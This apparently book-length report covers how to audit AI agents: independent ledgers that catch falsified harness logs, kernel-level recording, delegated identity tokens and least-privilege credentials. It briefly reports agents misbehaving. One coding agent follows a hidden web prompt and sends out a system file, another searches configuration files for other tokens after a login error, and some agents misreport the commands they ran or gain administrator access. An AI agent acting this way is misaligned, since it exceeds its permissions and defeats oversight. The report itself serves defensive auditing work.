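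| Model running the agent | Harnesses | Runs | Pairs of original and altered logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 140 | 115 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 140 | 115 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 84 | 66 |

A script made each altered copy by removing, changing or inventing one entry. Dai and colleagues repaired the script until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both copies side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5 percent of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. DeepSeek's model still picked correctly in 61 percent of the same pairs, so some alterations probably left traces.

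Three models and a panel of volunteers then read logs from the Claude runs. With each log, they received the failing test's output from before the run and the final code changes, neither of which came from the harness. They had to identify the fault the agent was working on and, in separate sessions, judge whether someone had altered the log. The models also had to quote their evidence and label it as corroborated if it rested on something other than the agent's own words. A mechanical rule checked those labels by identifying who had written each quoted passage.

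| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence the reader called corroborated | Evidence the rule found corroborated | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 runs | Not measured | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

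The logs helped the models find the fault. No model named it in more than 17 percent of runs when given only the final code. Claude Sonnet 5 had the advantage of reading runs by a copy of itself, but it also named the fault in 83 percent of DeepSeek's runs and 88 percent of GPT-5.5's.

The same readers were poor at detecting alterations. Gemini flagged the most altered logs, but it also flagged two in five clean ones. Claude had the best balance between detection and false alarms, but most of its alarms would still be false if alterations were rare. At the rates in the table, if 10 logs in 1,000 were altered, Claude would flag about 5 of them and about 52 clean logs. Only about one in twelve of its alarms would be real, compared with about one in fifty for Gemini.

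Omissions were especially hard to notice. Claude flagged 66 percent of the invented entries but only 39 percent of the omissions. Dai and colleagues also asked two of the models whether aider's logs were faithful accounts of the runs. Claude doubted 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 honest ones. DeepSeek's model doubted more of the honest logs (11 of 14) than of the logs with a missing reply (8 of 14). Stronger models might do better on clumsy edits, but not on an omission that leaves the log consistent.

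All three models also overrated their evidence, by 18 to 55 percentage points, compared with a lenient rule that counted tool output filed by the harness. Only 16 to 22 percent of the quoted passages came from outside the harness, partly because the experiment gave the readers just two such files. Companies that use a model to read agent logs, as METR did in its investigation of OpenAI's agents, should therefore not let the model grade its own evidence. Software can instead label each quoted passage with who or what wrote it.

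### The second writer

A harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so Dai and colleagues placed recorders at those two points. A proxy logs every request the harness sends to the model and every reply. A second program logs each process that starts in the environment, its exit code (a number that shows whether it succeeded) and each file that changes. Both recorders write to an append-only ledger, which the harness is not supposed to be able to change. The ledger uses a hash chain, and a public service timestamps its latest row. A third program copies the harness's own log as it grows, which exposes later edits.

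Software then compares the two accounts in both directions. It splits the harness's log into units, such as a passage of agent text, a tool call or a tool result, and searches the ledger for each unit's text. A unit with no match was invented or changed. It also searches the harness's log for each model-side unit of the ledger and reports any missing unit as an omission. Financial auditors make the same two checks when they test occurrence and completeness.

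An invented example with the accounts payable agent shows the possible results.

| Ledger | Agent log | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Model requests a change to supplier 114 | Same request | Match |
| Model requests a change to supplier 127 | No entry | Omission |
| Payment system returns "change rejected" | "Change accepted" | Changed entry |
| No entry | Agent reports that a second employee approved the changes | Invented entry |

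Nobody has to judge whether an entry looks plausible. But each log format needs its own rule for splitting the text, and each rule took 15 to 26 lines of code. Most formats also need exemptions for text that a harness legitimately logs without sending it to the model. For example, a run often ends before the harness returns the last tool result to the model, so that result appears in the log but not on the model side of the ledger.

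### How well the comparison worked

Dai and colleagues tested the comparison under increasingly realistic conditions.

| Logs | Conditions | Falsehoods found | Clean logs flagged for invented or changed entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 false aider logs | The testers knew what was false | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Claude runs | Rules written on these logs, with the original available | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
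| DeepSeek runs | One unfamiliar log at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with later exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs | All rules and exemptions fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The DeepSeek result depends on exemptions that Dai and colleagues added after reading the clean logs that the comparison had flagged. With only the exemptions they had named in advance, it flagged 37 clean logs, almost a third. The added exemptions reduced that number to one. Most of the 37 were flagged for the same harmless reason, which was that a final tool result never went back to the model, but an auditor using the original rules would still have had to investigate them all.

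The GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence because nobody could adjust the rules afterward. The comparison flagged none of the 84 clean logs for invented or changed entries. It correctly reported omissions in 15 of them, where SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. To check that the rules were not too loose, Dai and colleagues compared 199 clean logs with the ledger of a different task, and the software flagged every one.

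They later ran the two remaining harnesses, cline and opencode, under the same rules. After they corrected how the scoring script read opencode's database, the comparison found 52 of 56 alterations and again flagged none of the 56 clean logs. This brought the total to no false alarms in 140 clean logs. The true false-alarm rate could still be about 2 percent, even assuming the runs are independent, which understates the uncertainty because they share fourteen tasks. At that rate, a company with 10,000 runs a quarter might have to investigate 200 false alarms.

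New harnesses will also bring new formats. A few exemptions made the difference between one false alarm and 37, so an operator would have to retest the rules whenever an update changes what the harness logs. In an adversarial test, a model that knew the rules found a gap in the comparison, which Dai and colleagues then fixed.

Dai and colleagues conclude that a second writer, rather than a better reader, turns a log into evidence. The results support the value of a second writer, but the comparison was unequal because the software had the ledger and the readers who looked for alterations did not. When Dai and colleagues gave readers the ledger, the questions were about the fault and the agent's steps rather than alterations, and on the Claude runs the readers named the fault about as often as without it. A reader with both accounts might notice more alterations, but an auditor would have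 little reason to use one when software can compare the text.

### False results and dishonest operators

The model side of the ledger can't reveal a false result if the harness gives the same false result to both the model and its own log. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed a failing test's output to a pass before the model or the log received it. The false result then entered the ledger too, as part of the next request to the model. The environment side had recorded the test program's exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where the harness had a failing result to change. The environment side raised no alarm in 14 honest runs.

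Some transcripts in METR's investigation similarly showed a different command from the one that ran. A record of the processes that started could have exposed those entries if the agents had no access to it. An exit code is limited evidence, though, because it shows that a program failed but not what it printed, and many false results would not change it.

The ledger also needs protection from the harness. In the earlier runs, the harness inherited the credential for the ledger's database and could have added rows, though none of the five did. For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues gave the two writers separate database accounts. They also closed every network route out of the harness's environment except the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded.

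With that separation, the ledger is independent of the harness, but the operator still controls it. Dai and colleagues assume that the operator is honest. Whoever owns the database can remove its protections and rewrite it. The public timestamps only make a later rewrite harder to hide.

The model's provider holds copies of the model calls outside the operator's control. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and each matched the ledger byte for byte, which is strong evidence that the operator had not changed those calls. But they looked up each copy by the call's identifier, and an auditor who took the identifiers from the operator's ledger would miss any call the operator had deleted. To detect deletions, the auditor would also need the provider's own list of calls, or at least a count from its bills.

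Such copies may not always exist. When Dai and colleagues ran cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only 72 percent of cline's calls and 74 percent of opencode's. The copies also cover only the traffic with the model, so an auditor can't use them to confirm what the agent did to a file or a payment system.

### From coding tasks to office work

The experiment covered short programming tasks in a closed environment that one research team controlled. OpenAI's agents sometimes worked for days and exchanged messages with hundreds of other agents. Longer runs would produce more text to match, more interruptions and probably more harmless differences between the two accounts. The preprint gives no results for such runs.

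The environment side of the ledger records a coding agent's file changes, but an office agent also acts on systems that the recorder can't observe in the same way. When the accounts payable agent changes a supplier's bank details, the change happens on the payment system's server, and a recorder on the agent's machine might log only a network connection. The payment system's own history would have to serve as the environment side. The agent would also need a network route to the payment system, and the operator would have to log that route as carefully as the one to the model.

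The ledger used a modest amount of storage in the experiment. It needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checked, mostly to hold a copy of them. In practice it took 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the ledger kept each version. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call.

Privacy could be a bigger drawback, although Dai and colleagues do not discuss it. The ledger contains every request to the model and every reply. For the accounts payable agent, that would include supplier letters, bank details and anything else in the files it reads. The operator would have to protect a second copy of this material and decide who may read it and when to delete it. Replacing each message with a hash would break these checks, because they look for passages inside messages.

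### Recording from the operating system's kernel

A company can also record an agent without routing its traffic through a proxy. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recorder that uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, verified programs inside the operating system's kernel. One program reads the traffic between the agent and the model where a standard encryption library encrypts or decrypts it. Another records the processes the agent starts, the files it opens and the network connections it makes.

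AgentSight then links model replies to system events by tracing which process started which, looking for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and matching file names, web addresses or commands in the reply with those in the events. A separate language model checks the combined record for suspicious behaviour.

In one test, a coding agent had to build a program whose instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent a system file containing account names to an outside server. The recorder, AgentSight, captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and its language model identified the attack. This was a single demonstration, and Zheng and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate. AgentSight slowed the agent by an average of 2.9 percent across three programming tasks.

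AgentSight works with an unmodified harness, even a closed-source one, so a company could use it with products that the audit of sixteen frameworks had to exclude. It would record a process that the harness's log omits. But Zheng and colleagues did not compare AgentSight's record with the harness's log, so they did not measure how many omissions or false entries this would reveal. They call the points where AgentSight records "tamper-proof", which is true only while the agent lacks administrator access to the machine. Some of OpenAI's agents gained such access to systems they attacked.

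### Logs that other parties witness

Dai and colleagues took part of their approach from work on networks whose members don't trust each other. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) has each machine keep its own log. When a machine sends a message, it attaches a signed hash of its log up to and including that message. The receiver logs the message and returns a signed hash of its own log. If either machine later drops or changes the entry, its log no longer matches the signed hash the other holds.

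Other machines, acting as witnesses, regularly fetch a machine's log and feed the recorded inputs into a reference copy of its software. If the copy's output differs from the one in the log, the witnesses can prove that the machine departed from its program. This works only if the software is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, and if the machine under review or at least one of its witnesses is honest.

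A language model usually fails the first requirement, because it can answer the same request differently each time. A witness might instead treat the model's replies as recorded inputs and replay only the harness, which is ordinary software, but Dai and colleagues did not test this. The exchange of signatures is easier to adapt. If the provider and the operator signed a hash for every model call, the operator could not delete a call without contradicting a signature that the provider held. This would expose deletions that looking up copies one identifier at a time can miss, as receipts signed by the receiving service do for tool calls.

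Witnesses still can't tell whether a machine reports outside information truthfully. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Likewise, two matching accounts can prove that the agent received a supplier's letter, but not that the supplier wrote it.

### A true record that lacks the answer

An accurate log may also omit what an auditor needs to know. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) uses 64 synthetic cases, each with records of one agent decision, to test whether those records can establish facts such as who acted, on what authority and under which policy. Methods that checked only whether a trace existed, or whether it had the expected format, overstated what the records established in 75 percent of the cases. A method that checked only for a ledger did so in 50 percent.

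Solozobov also tested a method that examines each question separately. It never overstated what a record proved, but its average accuracy was only 56 percent, so it presumably rejected many records that were good enough. Solozobov built all the cases himself and derived the correct answers from how he built them, so the percentages may not hold for real logs. But the distinction applies to the accounts payable agent. A ledger could match the agent's log perfectly and prove that the model requested a change of bank details, yet contain nothing about whether the clerk was authorized to request it.

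## Telling the agent from the user it acts for

Suppose the payment system's history contains this entry:

```
2026-10-05 09:12:07 UTC | user: clerk | supplier 114 | bank account changed
```

At 09:12 the clerk was in a meeting, and the accounts payable agent was working through the morning's letters under the clerk's login. The entry is genuine and no others are missing, so tests of integrity and completeness would both pass. But an auditor can't tell from the entry whether the clerk or the agent changed the account, because the payment system received only the clerk's identity. How the agent logs in determines whether the system also receives the agent's identity.

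### Four ways to log in

The simplest way to give an agent access is with a password or key that other people or programs also use. Kasselman and colleagues call fixed keys of this kind an antipattern for agent identity, because a key doesn't identify who is using it, works for anyone who copies it, usually stays valid for a long time and is hard to replace. Railway's record of the deletion at PocketOS therefore identified only a token.

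When an agent uses its own service account, its actions can be traced to the agent but not to the clerk who made the request. The account also needs enough access to serve everyone who might ask, so a clerk could use the agent to do something that the clerk's own account would not allow. The IETF slide deck *AI Authorization (AAuth)* proposes replacing such high-privilege accounts with tokens tied to the user. This is easy when the user reaches the agent through a web browser, where the user can log in, but harder over the phone, which the slides call the "truck driver problem".

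The remaining choices are impersonation and delegation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, formally defines them by whom the token identifies. An impersonation token identifies only the clerk, while a delegation token also identifies the agent.

| How the agent logs in | Whom the payment system's history can name | What revocation does |
|---|---|---|
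| Shared password or key | The shared account, whoever used it | Cuts off every person and program that uses the same secret |
| Own service account | The agent only | Stops the agent for everyone it serves |
| Impersonation | The clerk only | Stops the agent alone if it has a separate token; if it uses the clerk's password, the clerk needs a new one too |
| Delegation | The clerk and the agent | Can stop the agent entirely, or only its work for one clerk |

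With impersonation, the authorization server's grant log may still help. The server may have identified the token's recipient as an agent, although Jones and colleagues do not require this. If the server and the payment system recorded the same token identifier, an auditor could match the two entries and find the agent.

Revocation does not always take effect at once. Some tokens are signed documents that a service can check without contacting the authorization server, so the service will accept them until they expire unless it is notified of the revocation. For other tokens, the service must check with the server that the token is still active. At its usual rate, spread evenly over the day, the accounts payable agent could take about 92 more actions on a signed token with an hour left, or about eight with five minutes left.

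### The case for authenticated delegation

Banks, suppliers and other outsiders also have reason to want to know whether they are dealing with an agent. South and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the specific actions. The person would create a digital authorization for the agent to present and the service to check. People already do something similar when they let a calendar application read their appointments. South and colleagues think agents need more care, whether they run on the user's machine or at a vendor, because they are autonomous and highly capable.

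Impersonation hides the agent from the third party, a service account hides the user, and a shared key can hide both. Only delegation can meet all of South and colleagues' conditions. If a bank could recognise agents, it might set a lower payment limit for them than for the people they represent.

However, the scheme identifies only agents that present an authorization. If the clerk gives an agent the clerk's password, the login looks ordinary to the bank. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that users log in with something like a passkey, a cryptographic key that replaces the password. That leaves no password to hand over, but an agent that controls the clerk's browser after login still works inside the clerk's session. Although a valid authorization is good evidence that an agent acted, an auditor therefore can't take its absence as evidence that a person did.

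### Exchanging the clerk's token

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program get limited access to a service, often with a user's approval. Jones and colleagues wrote OAuth's token exchange extension for web services in general, but it works for agents without changes. Delegation could work as follows for the change of bank details.

1. The clerk logs in and receives a token from the authorization server. The token names the clerk as its subject and, in a field called `may_act`, names the agent as a party that may act for the clerk.
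2. The agent's harness, or a proxy that holds its credentials, obtains another token that identifies the agent.
3. The harness or proxy sends both to the authorization server, with the clerk's token as `subject_token` and the agent's as `actor_token`. It also names the system it wants to reach and the access it wants there.
4. The server validates both tokens and applies the company's policy, which can include checking that `may_act` names this agent.
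5. The server issues a new token for the payment system.

Decoded, the new token might contain this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "exp": 1791191700,
  "scope": "suppliers.write",
  "sub": "clerk@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "ap-agent@company.example"
  }
}
```

The `iss` field names the server that issued the token, and `aud` names the only system that should accept it. The number after `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 09:15 UTC on 5 October 2026. The `scope` field limits what the holder may do. The clerk is the subject (`sub`), and the agent is the actor (`act`). With this token, the payment system could have written a more useful entry:

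```
2026-10-05 09:12:07 UTC | user: clerk | actor: ap-agent | supplier 114 | bank account changed
```

A payment system will name the agent in its history only if its software copies the `act` field there. If the software reads only the subject, the entry will name only the user, even if the company set up delegation correctly.

The authorization server also controls whether the token it issues includes the actor. If the harness leaves out the `actor_token`, delegation is impossible, and the server may issue a token that lets the agent impersonate the clerk. An auditor can test this by using a test account to send a request without the `actor_token`. If the server issues a token anyway, the company relies on the harness to identify the agent.

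Tokens can also be stolen. Those in Jones and colleagues' examples last for a minute or an hour, and anyone who holds a bearer token can use it without further proof. A thief who copied the clerk's delegated token could use it until 09:15, and the payment system would record the clerk and the agent. The `act` field therefore identifies the party the server authorized, which is usually but not necessarily the one that made the call.

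### A second agent in the chain

Now suppose the accounts payable agent doesn't change the bank details itself but passes the job to a second agent that maintains supplier records. The records agent exchanges the token it receives for a new one, and the authorization server places one `act` field inside another:

```
"sub": "clerk@company.example",
"act": {
  "sub": "records-agent@company.example",
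  "act": {
    "sub": "ap-agent@company.example"
  }
}
```

The outer field names the agent now acting, and the inner one names the agent that acted before it. An auditor can read the whole path from the clerk to the payment system in one token if each step kept the earlier fields. Other methods of delegation leave different records.

| What the records agent does | Names in the token that reaches the payment system |
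|---|---|
| Exchanges the token at a server that keeps the chain | Clerk, accounts payable agent, records agent |
| Exchanges it at a server that keeps only the current actor | Clerk, records agent |
| Forwards the accounts payable agent's token unchanged | Clerk, accounts payable agent |
| Uses its own service account | Records agent |

The forwarded token is the most misleading, because its signature is valid but it names an agent that did not make the call. Kasselman and colleagues advise against letting tools, which may themselves be agents, forward the tokens they receive.

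Even a complete chain in the token is only a record, because Jones and colleagues forbid the receiving system to consider earlier actors when it decides whether to allow an action. Suppose that after an incident the company barred the accounts payable agent from changing bank details. The payment system would have to ignore that agent's name in the inner field and allow the change if the records agent had permission. The company would need to enforce the ban at the authorization server, before the server issues the new token.

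Revocation can fail along the same path. The standard does not tie the new token in an exchange to the old one, and whether revoking the old token also revokes the new one depends on the implementation. If an administrator cancels the accounts payable agent's token at 09:13, the records agent's token may keep working. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called VERA that revokes individual links in a graph of delegations. A shared agent keeps its access as long as another independent path of authorization remains valid. If purchasing staff also used the records agent, an administrator could withdraw the accounts payable agent's authority over it without interrupting the purchasing staff's work.

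Several IETF drafts propose fixes to the chain itself. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the token exchange standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating a chain across several exchanges. They define six profiles, including ones that disclose the full chain, part of it or only the current actor. A company that disclosed only the current actor would give an outside service less information about its internal agents, but would have to keep the rest of the chain elsewhere for its auditors.

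McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing specifications also do not classify what kind of entity an actor is. A bank that receives the sample token can see that `ap-agent` acts for the clerk, but only the name suggests that it is an AI agent rather than an assistant or an ordinary script. The `act` field alone therefore does not meet South and colleagues' first condition.

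### The IETF's agent identity draft

Kasselman and colleagues' draft defines an Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS, which is a list of functions, not a product. For each function, such as identifying or authorizing an agent, the draft names existing standards that a company can use. IDPro has published a first-hand account of the reasoning: "we don’t have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, adopted the draft, and by 9 September 2026 a working-group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced it. The group is now responsible for the text, but adoption does not make it a standard. The rules described here come from the July 2026 version.

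Each agent must have exactly one unique identifier, which stays the same for the life of that identity, and a credential that cryptographically proves the agent controls that identifier. The credential must expire, and the draft recommends a short life. The language model must never have access to the credential, the same separation that Anthropic made with its vault. An agent can also sign each request with a private key, so that a stolen token is not enough on its own.

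A stable identifier helps an auditor follow an agent through several systems, but it may not show that a team has changed the agent's model or instructions. A company can check the agent's software and configuration before issuing or renewing a credential. If the company keeps the results, an auditor can compare them with the change tickets.

The draft distinguishes grants that a user gives an agent from grants that an agent obtains for itself. For a user's grant, the clerk logs in to the authorization server, usually in a browser, and approves the requested access. The server sends the agent a code, which the agent exchanges for a token after proving its own identity. The agent never receives the clerk's password. The token names the clerk in `sub` and the agent in `client_id`, which identifies the program that requested the token. If the payment system logs both fields, an auditor can tell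 the clerk from the agent even without an `act` field.

An agent that obtains its own grant authenticates without a user, so its token names only the agent. This is accurate for a nightly check that nobody requested. But if the agent used the same grant to carry out a clerk's request, the record would omit the clerk, as it would with a service account. An auditor who finds an entry without a user should check whether a user requested the task.

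The strictest approval rule in the draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires the agent to tie the user's confirmation to a grant from the authorization server, which makes the final decision. Many agent products show a confirmation button before a sensitive action, but a click on it is not authorization by itself.

The harness typically displays the button and reports the click, so a faulty or compromised harness could report a click that never happened. Under the draft, the authorization server can instead contact the user directly, for example through an authenticator app on the clerk's phone, and issue the grant only after the clerk agrees. This gives auditors a record outside the harness, though usually still inside the company. If Kiro's authorization prompts had worked this way, Amazon could have checked the engineer's answer without relying on Kiro's log.

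That solution is incomplete. Kasselman and colleagues note that the protocol they recommend for contacting the user is poorly suited to confirmations in the middle of a task, and that this may need more work. A grant also doesn't prove that the clerk understood the request. If the message on the phone says "update supplier" but omits the new account number, the clerk's approval doesn't show that they agreed to that number.

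The draft requires durable, tamper-evident logs of authorization decisions and of what the company later did about them. With these logs and the tokens, an auditor could answer most questions about the change at 09:12.

| Question | Where the draft provides the answer |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | The `client_id` field of the token |
| For whom? | The `sub` field |
| On which system, and with what access? | The `aud` and `scope` fields |
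| As part of which transaction? | The unique identifier in a transaction token, a narrower token for a single transaction |
| Did the company allow it, or withdraw access later? | The log of authorization decisions and remedies |

Services should log a token's identifier or hash, not the whole token. The auditor can then match the payment system's entry to the grant log without handling a credential that might still work.

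None of these records shows why the agent requested the access. Under the draft, the agent translates its task, called its "mission", into specific access requests, but how it does so is out of scope. If an injected instruction in a supplier's letter distorted that translation, the grant could still be valid and every field correct. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), a separate IETF draft, argues that auditors need records that link intent, delegation, authorization and execution. Intent is the hardest of these to verify because much of the evidence for it is text the model wrote.

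*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from Anthropic, adapts AIMS for platforms that run many agents for each customer. The authorization server establishes trust in the platform once, after which the platform can create agents without registering each one with the server. The platform never reuses an agent's identifier, so an old log entry can't later appear to refer to a different agent. But the identifier is opaque and the authorization server has no advance list of agents, so an auditor would need the platform's directory to learn what each identifier stands for.

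### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products, is working on the same problem. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside companies. They suggested office work, security analysis and software development as uses. The project would exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, at least at first.

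The concept paper consists mostly of questions. Booth and colleagues ask how to handle authority when an agent acts on someone's behalf, and how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. On auditing, they ask how to make agents log their actions and intent in a verifiable, tamper-resistant way, and how to tie those actions back to a person's authorization. The wording implies that agents will write their own logs. If NIST keeps that approach, its eventual design will also need a record that the agent doesn't write, for the reasons that Dai and colleagues' experiment showed.

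The comment period closed on 2 April, and *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources, and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. NIST also used the comments for a post about risky identity practices for agents, many of which it considers the same problems that have troubled identity management for decades. Galluzzo is due to present the next steps on 10 November 2026.

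The planned end product is a practice guide with worked examples from NIST's laboratories. The guide could be more useful to auditors than another list of principles because it could show which fields actually reach the logs when products from different vendors exchange tokens.

### What Microsoft records

Microsoft already sells products that give agents identities and record their activity. Purview, its compliance service, records use of Copilot, the AI assistant in programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Entra, its identity service, manages the accounts of people, applications and agents.

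If a customer has enabled auditing, Purview logs Copilot activity without further configuration. According to Microsoft, each interaction produces a separate entry that includes the user who started it, when and where it took place, the files, emails or other content Copilot accessed, and details of the AI system, such as any agents involved. An entry can therefore identify both the user and the agent. Purview can also cover AI applications from other companies, but Microsoft charges for those records by use.

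The audit entry does not tell the whole story of an interaction. For detailed interaction data, Microsoft directs customers to eDiscovery, its tools for finding material for legal cases and investigations. An undated training page also lists these gaps:

- The entries leave out the identity of the device.
- Purview can't audit Copilot interactions in Teams when transcripts are off.
- The entries don't capture actions that refer to transcripts.

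According to the same page, the logs do not capture changes to Copilot's configuration, but Microsoft's audit overview now covers administrators' activities, so that gap seems to have closed. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes another gap, since fixed, in the audit records of Copilot's use of files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage service.

Purview keeps audit entries for 180 days by default, which is too short for many annual audits. The period depends on the customer's licence and settings. An auditor who began work on 1 January 2027 would find no entries from before 5 July 2026 unless the company had arranged to keep them longer.

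The prompts and responses have separate retention rules. Microsoft's *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses* explains that the company stores copies of them in users' mailboxes, partly in hidden folders, and keeps them for as long as the customer's policy requires. An auditor might therefore find an entry showing that Copilot opened a contract but no record of what the user asked, or the reverse. The auditor should check both retention periods before relying on either record.

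Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents their own identities. Administrators create these from a blueprint, a parent definition that can cover many agents. On the blueprint's page, they can see every agent identity created from it, revoke the blueprint's permissions and read its audit and sign-in logs. An owner handles technical administration, and a sponsor is accountable for the agent's purpose and lifecycle decisions. This would help with the access reviews described earlier, because a reviewer could examine one blueprint instead of hundreds of short-lived identities and would have a named person to ask.

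Entra also lets administrators filter sign-ins to show only those by agents, as Petri's *Microsoft Entra Gets New Logging Tools for Agent and Service Monitoring* reports. But Microsoft says that the activity logs for Graph, the interface through which programs reach much of a customer's Microsoft data, do not currently separate agents from other identities. Requests from agent identities appear as requests from applications, and requests from agents with their own user accounts appear as requests from users.

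In this invented example, both Graph entries look like the work of employees. An auditor has to combine the Graph log with Entra's sign-in log to tell the agent from the user.

| Entry in the Graph log | Same ID in the Entra sign-in log | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| User 4410 opened a supplier contract | An employee's account | The clerk |
| User 7f31 opened a supplier contract | An agent's user account | The agent |

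The match works only while both logs still exist, so the company has to keep the sign-in log for at least as long as the Graph log. The match also fails if the agent signs in as user 4410, because both logs would then record its activity as an employee's.

The independence of these records depends on who runs the agent. If a company builds its own agent and lets it read documents through Graph, Microsoft's log comes from a party other than the agent and its harness. With Copilot, Microsoft both runs the agent and writes the record. In either case, the customer decides whether to enable Purview auditing and influences how long entries are kept, so an external auditor should check whether anyone changed those settings during the period under review.

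## Limiting what an agent's credentials can do

If the payment system records both the clerk and the accounts payable agent in its history, an auditor can tell who changed a supplier's bank details, but the record doesn't prevent a fraudulent change. Whether the agent can make one depends on what its credentials allow and what the company checks when the agent uses them.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives advice on both points. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD's ACSC, wrote it with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

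### The agencies' advice

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories and illustrate each with a scenario.

| Risk | What can go wrong | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | Attackers compromise a minor tool used by a procurement agent, then change contracts and approve payments with the agent's access |
| Design and configuration | The system grants too much or checks permissions only once | A customer support agent relies on permissions from start-up after attackers compromise a scheduling component |
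| Behavioural | The agent pursues a goal in an unintended way, or someone manipulates it | An agent that installs security patches also deletes firewall logs at a malicious insider's request |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents keep handing each other vague subtasks until the system is overloaded, then accept one another's errors as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which component caused an action | Several agents jointly make a wrong payment, and their separate logs don't explain it |

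Excess access matters beyond the first category. The patching agent could delete the firewall logs only because it had write access to the whole file system. NSA (2026) notes in its summary that over-privileged agents can make a single compromise more damaging.

The agencies advise companies never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, the second rule would exclude the accounts payable agent, since one wrong account number can send a large payment to a thief. But the agencies also describe controls for high-impact actions, including requiring a person's approval first. A company can follow both recommendations if the agent only prepares a risky change and a person decides whether to make it.

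ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend isolating agents so they cannot write to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log. They want companies to record tool use, tool results and every change of identity or privilege. They also recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. A second record of this kind worked in Dai and colleagues' experiment. The agencies acknowledge that agent logs are large and repetitive but do not say how long to keep them.

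The agencies' weakest recommendation is to allow several agents to approve actions with moderate stakes, which adds little if they all run on the same model. The agencies also give no measurements of how well any of their recommendations work, so evidence of that has to come from other sources.

### One agent, before and after

Suppose the accounts payable agent began as a trial, and a developer gave it whatever access made the trial work. The hypothetical permissions below show that original access and a narrower set that follows the agencies' advice.

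| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A service account shared with two reporting scripts | Its own identity, with a named owner |
| Supplier records | Read and change every field | Read the record for the current letter; correct spelling in its address |
| Bank details | Change at any time | One change at a time, after a second employee approves it |
| Invoices | Read, create, edit and delete | Read, and create drafts |
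| Payments | Create and release | No access |
| Email | Read and send from the department's mailbox | Read supplier letters, and save replies as drafts |
| Logs | Edit the log files | No access; a gateway writes them |
| Credential | A key in a configuration file, valid for a year | Five-minute tokens that a proxy holds |
| Revocation | Nobody has tried it | The owner tests it every quarter |

If the agent has its own identity, the company can revoke its access without stopping the two scripts. The agencies also want the company to keep a registry of approved agents and regularly compare it with the agents that are running. Systems should refuse any agent or key that is not in the registry. The company could record each agent's owner there.

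Removing the key from the configuration file helps protect it from the agent as well as from outside thieves. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. The agent at PocketOS found its token similarly. Moving the tokens to a proxy defeats such a search only if nobody has left other credentials on the machine.

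Reading and writing need separate permissions because the agent reads text that outsiders wrote. The agencies suggest splitting the work between roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". One agent could read each letter with a read-only token and fill in a form with the supplier's number and new account number. A second program would submit the form. An instruction hidden in the letter would reach that program only if the form had room for free text, but the letter could still supply a false account number.

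For high-impact actions, the agencies recommend just-in-time credentials, which the company issues only when an action needs them. After the second employee approves new bank details, the authorization server could issue a token that allows one change to supplier 114's record. The payment system should still compare the submitted account number with the approved one, because the agent could otherwise get approval for one number and enter another.

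An agent's owner should rehearse revoking its access, because cancelling one token may leave others working. The owner can cancel the agent's access during a quiet hour, have a tester try a harmless call with every token the agent could use, and note when each one stops working. The test should include tokens that other agents obtained on this agent's behalf. The test also shows whether systems check permission at every call, as the agencies recommend, or rely on an earlier decision.

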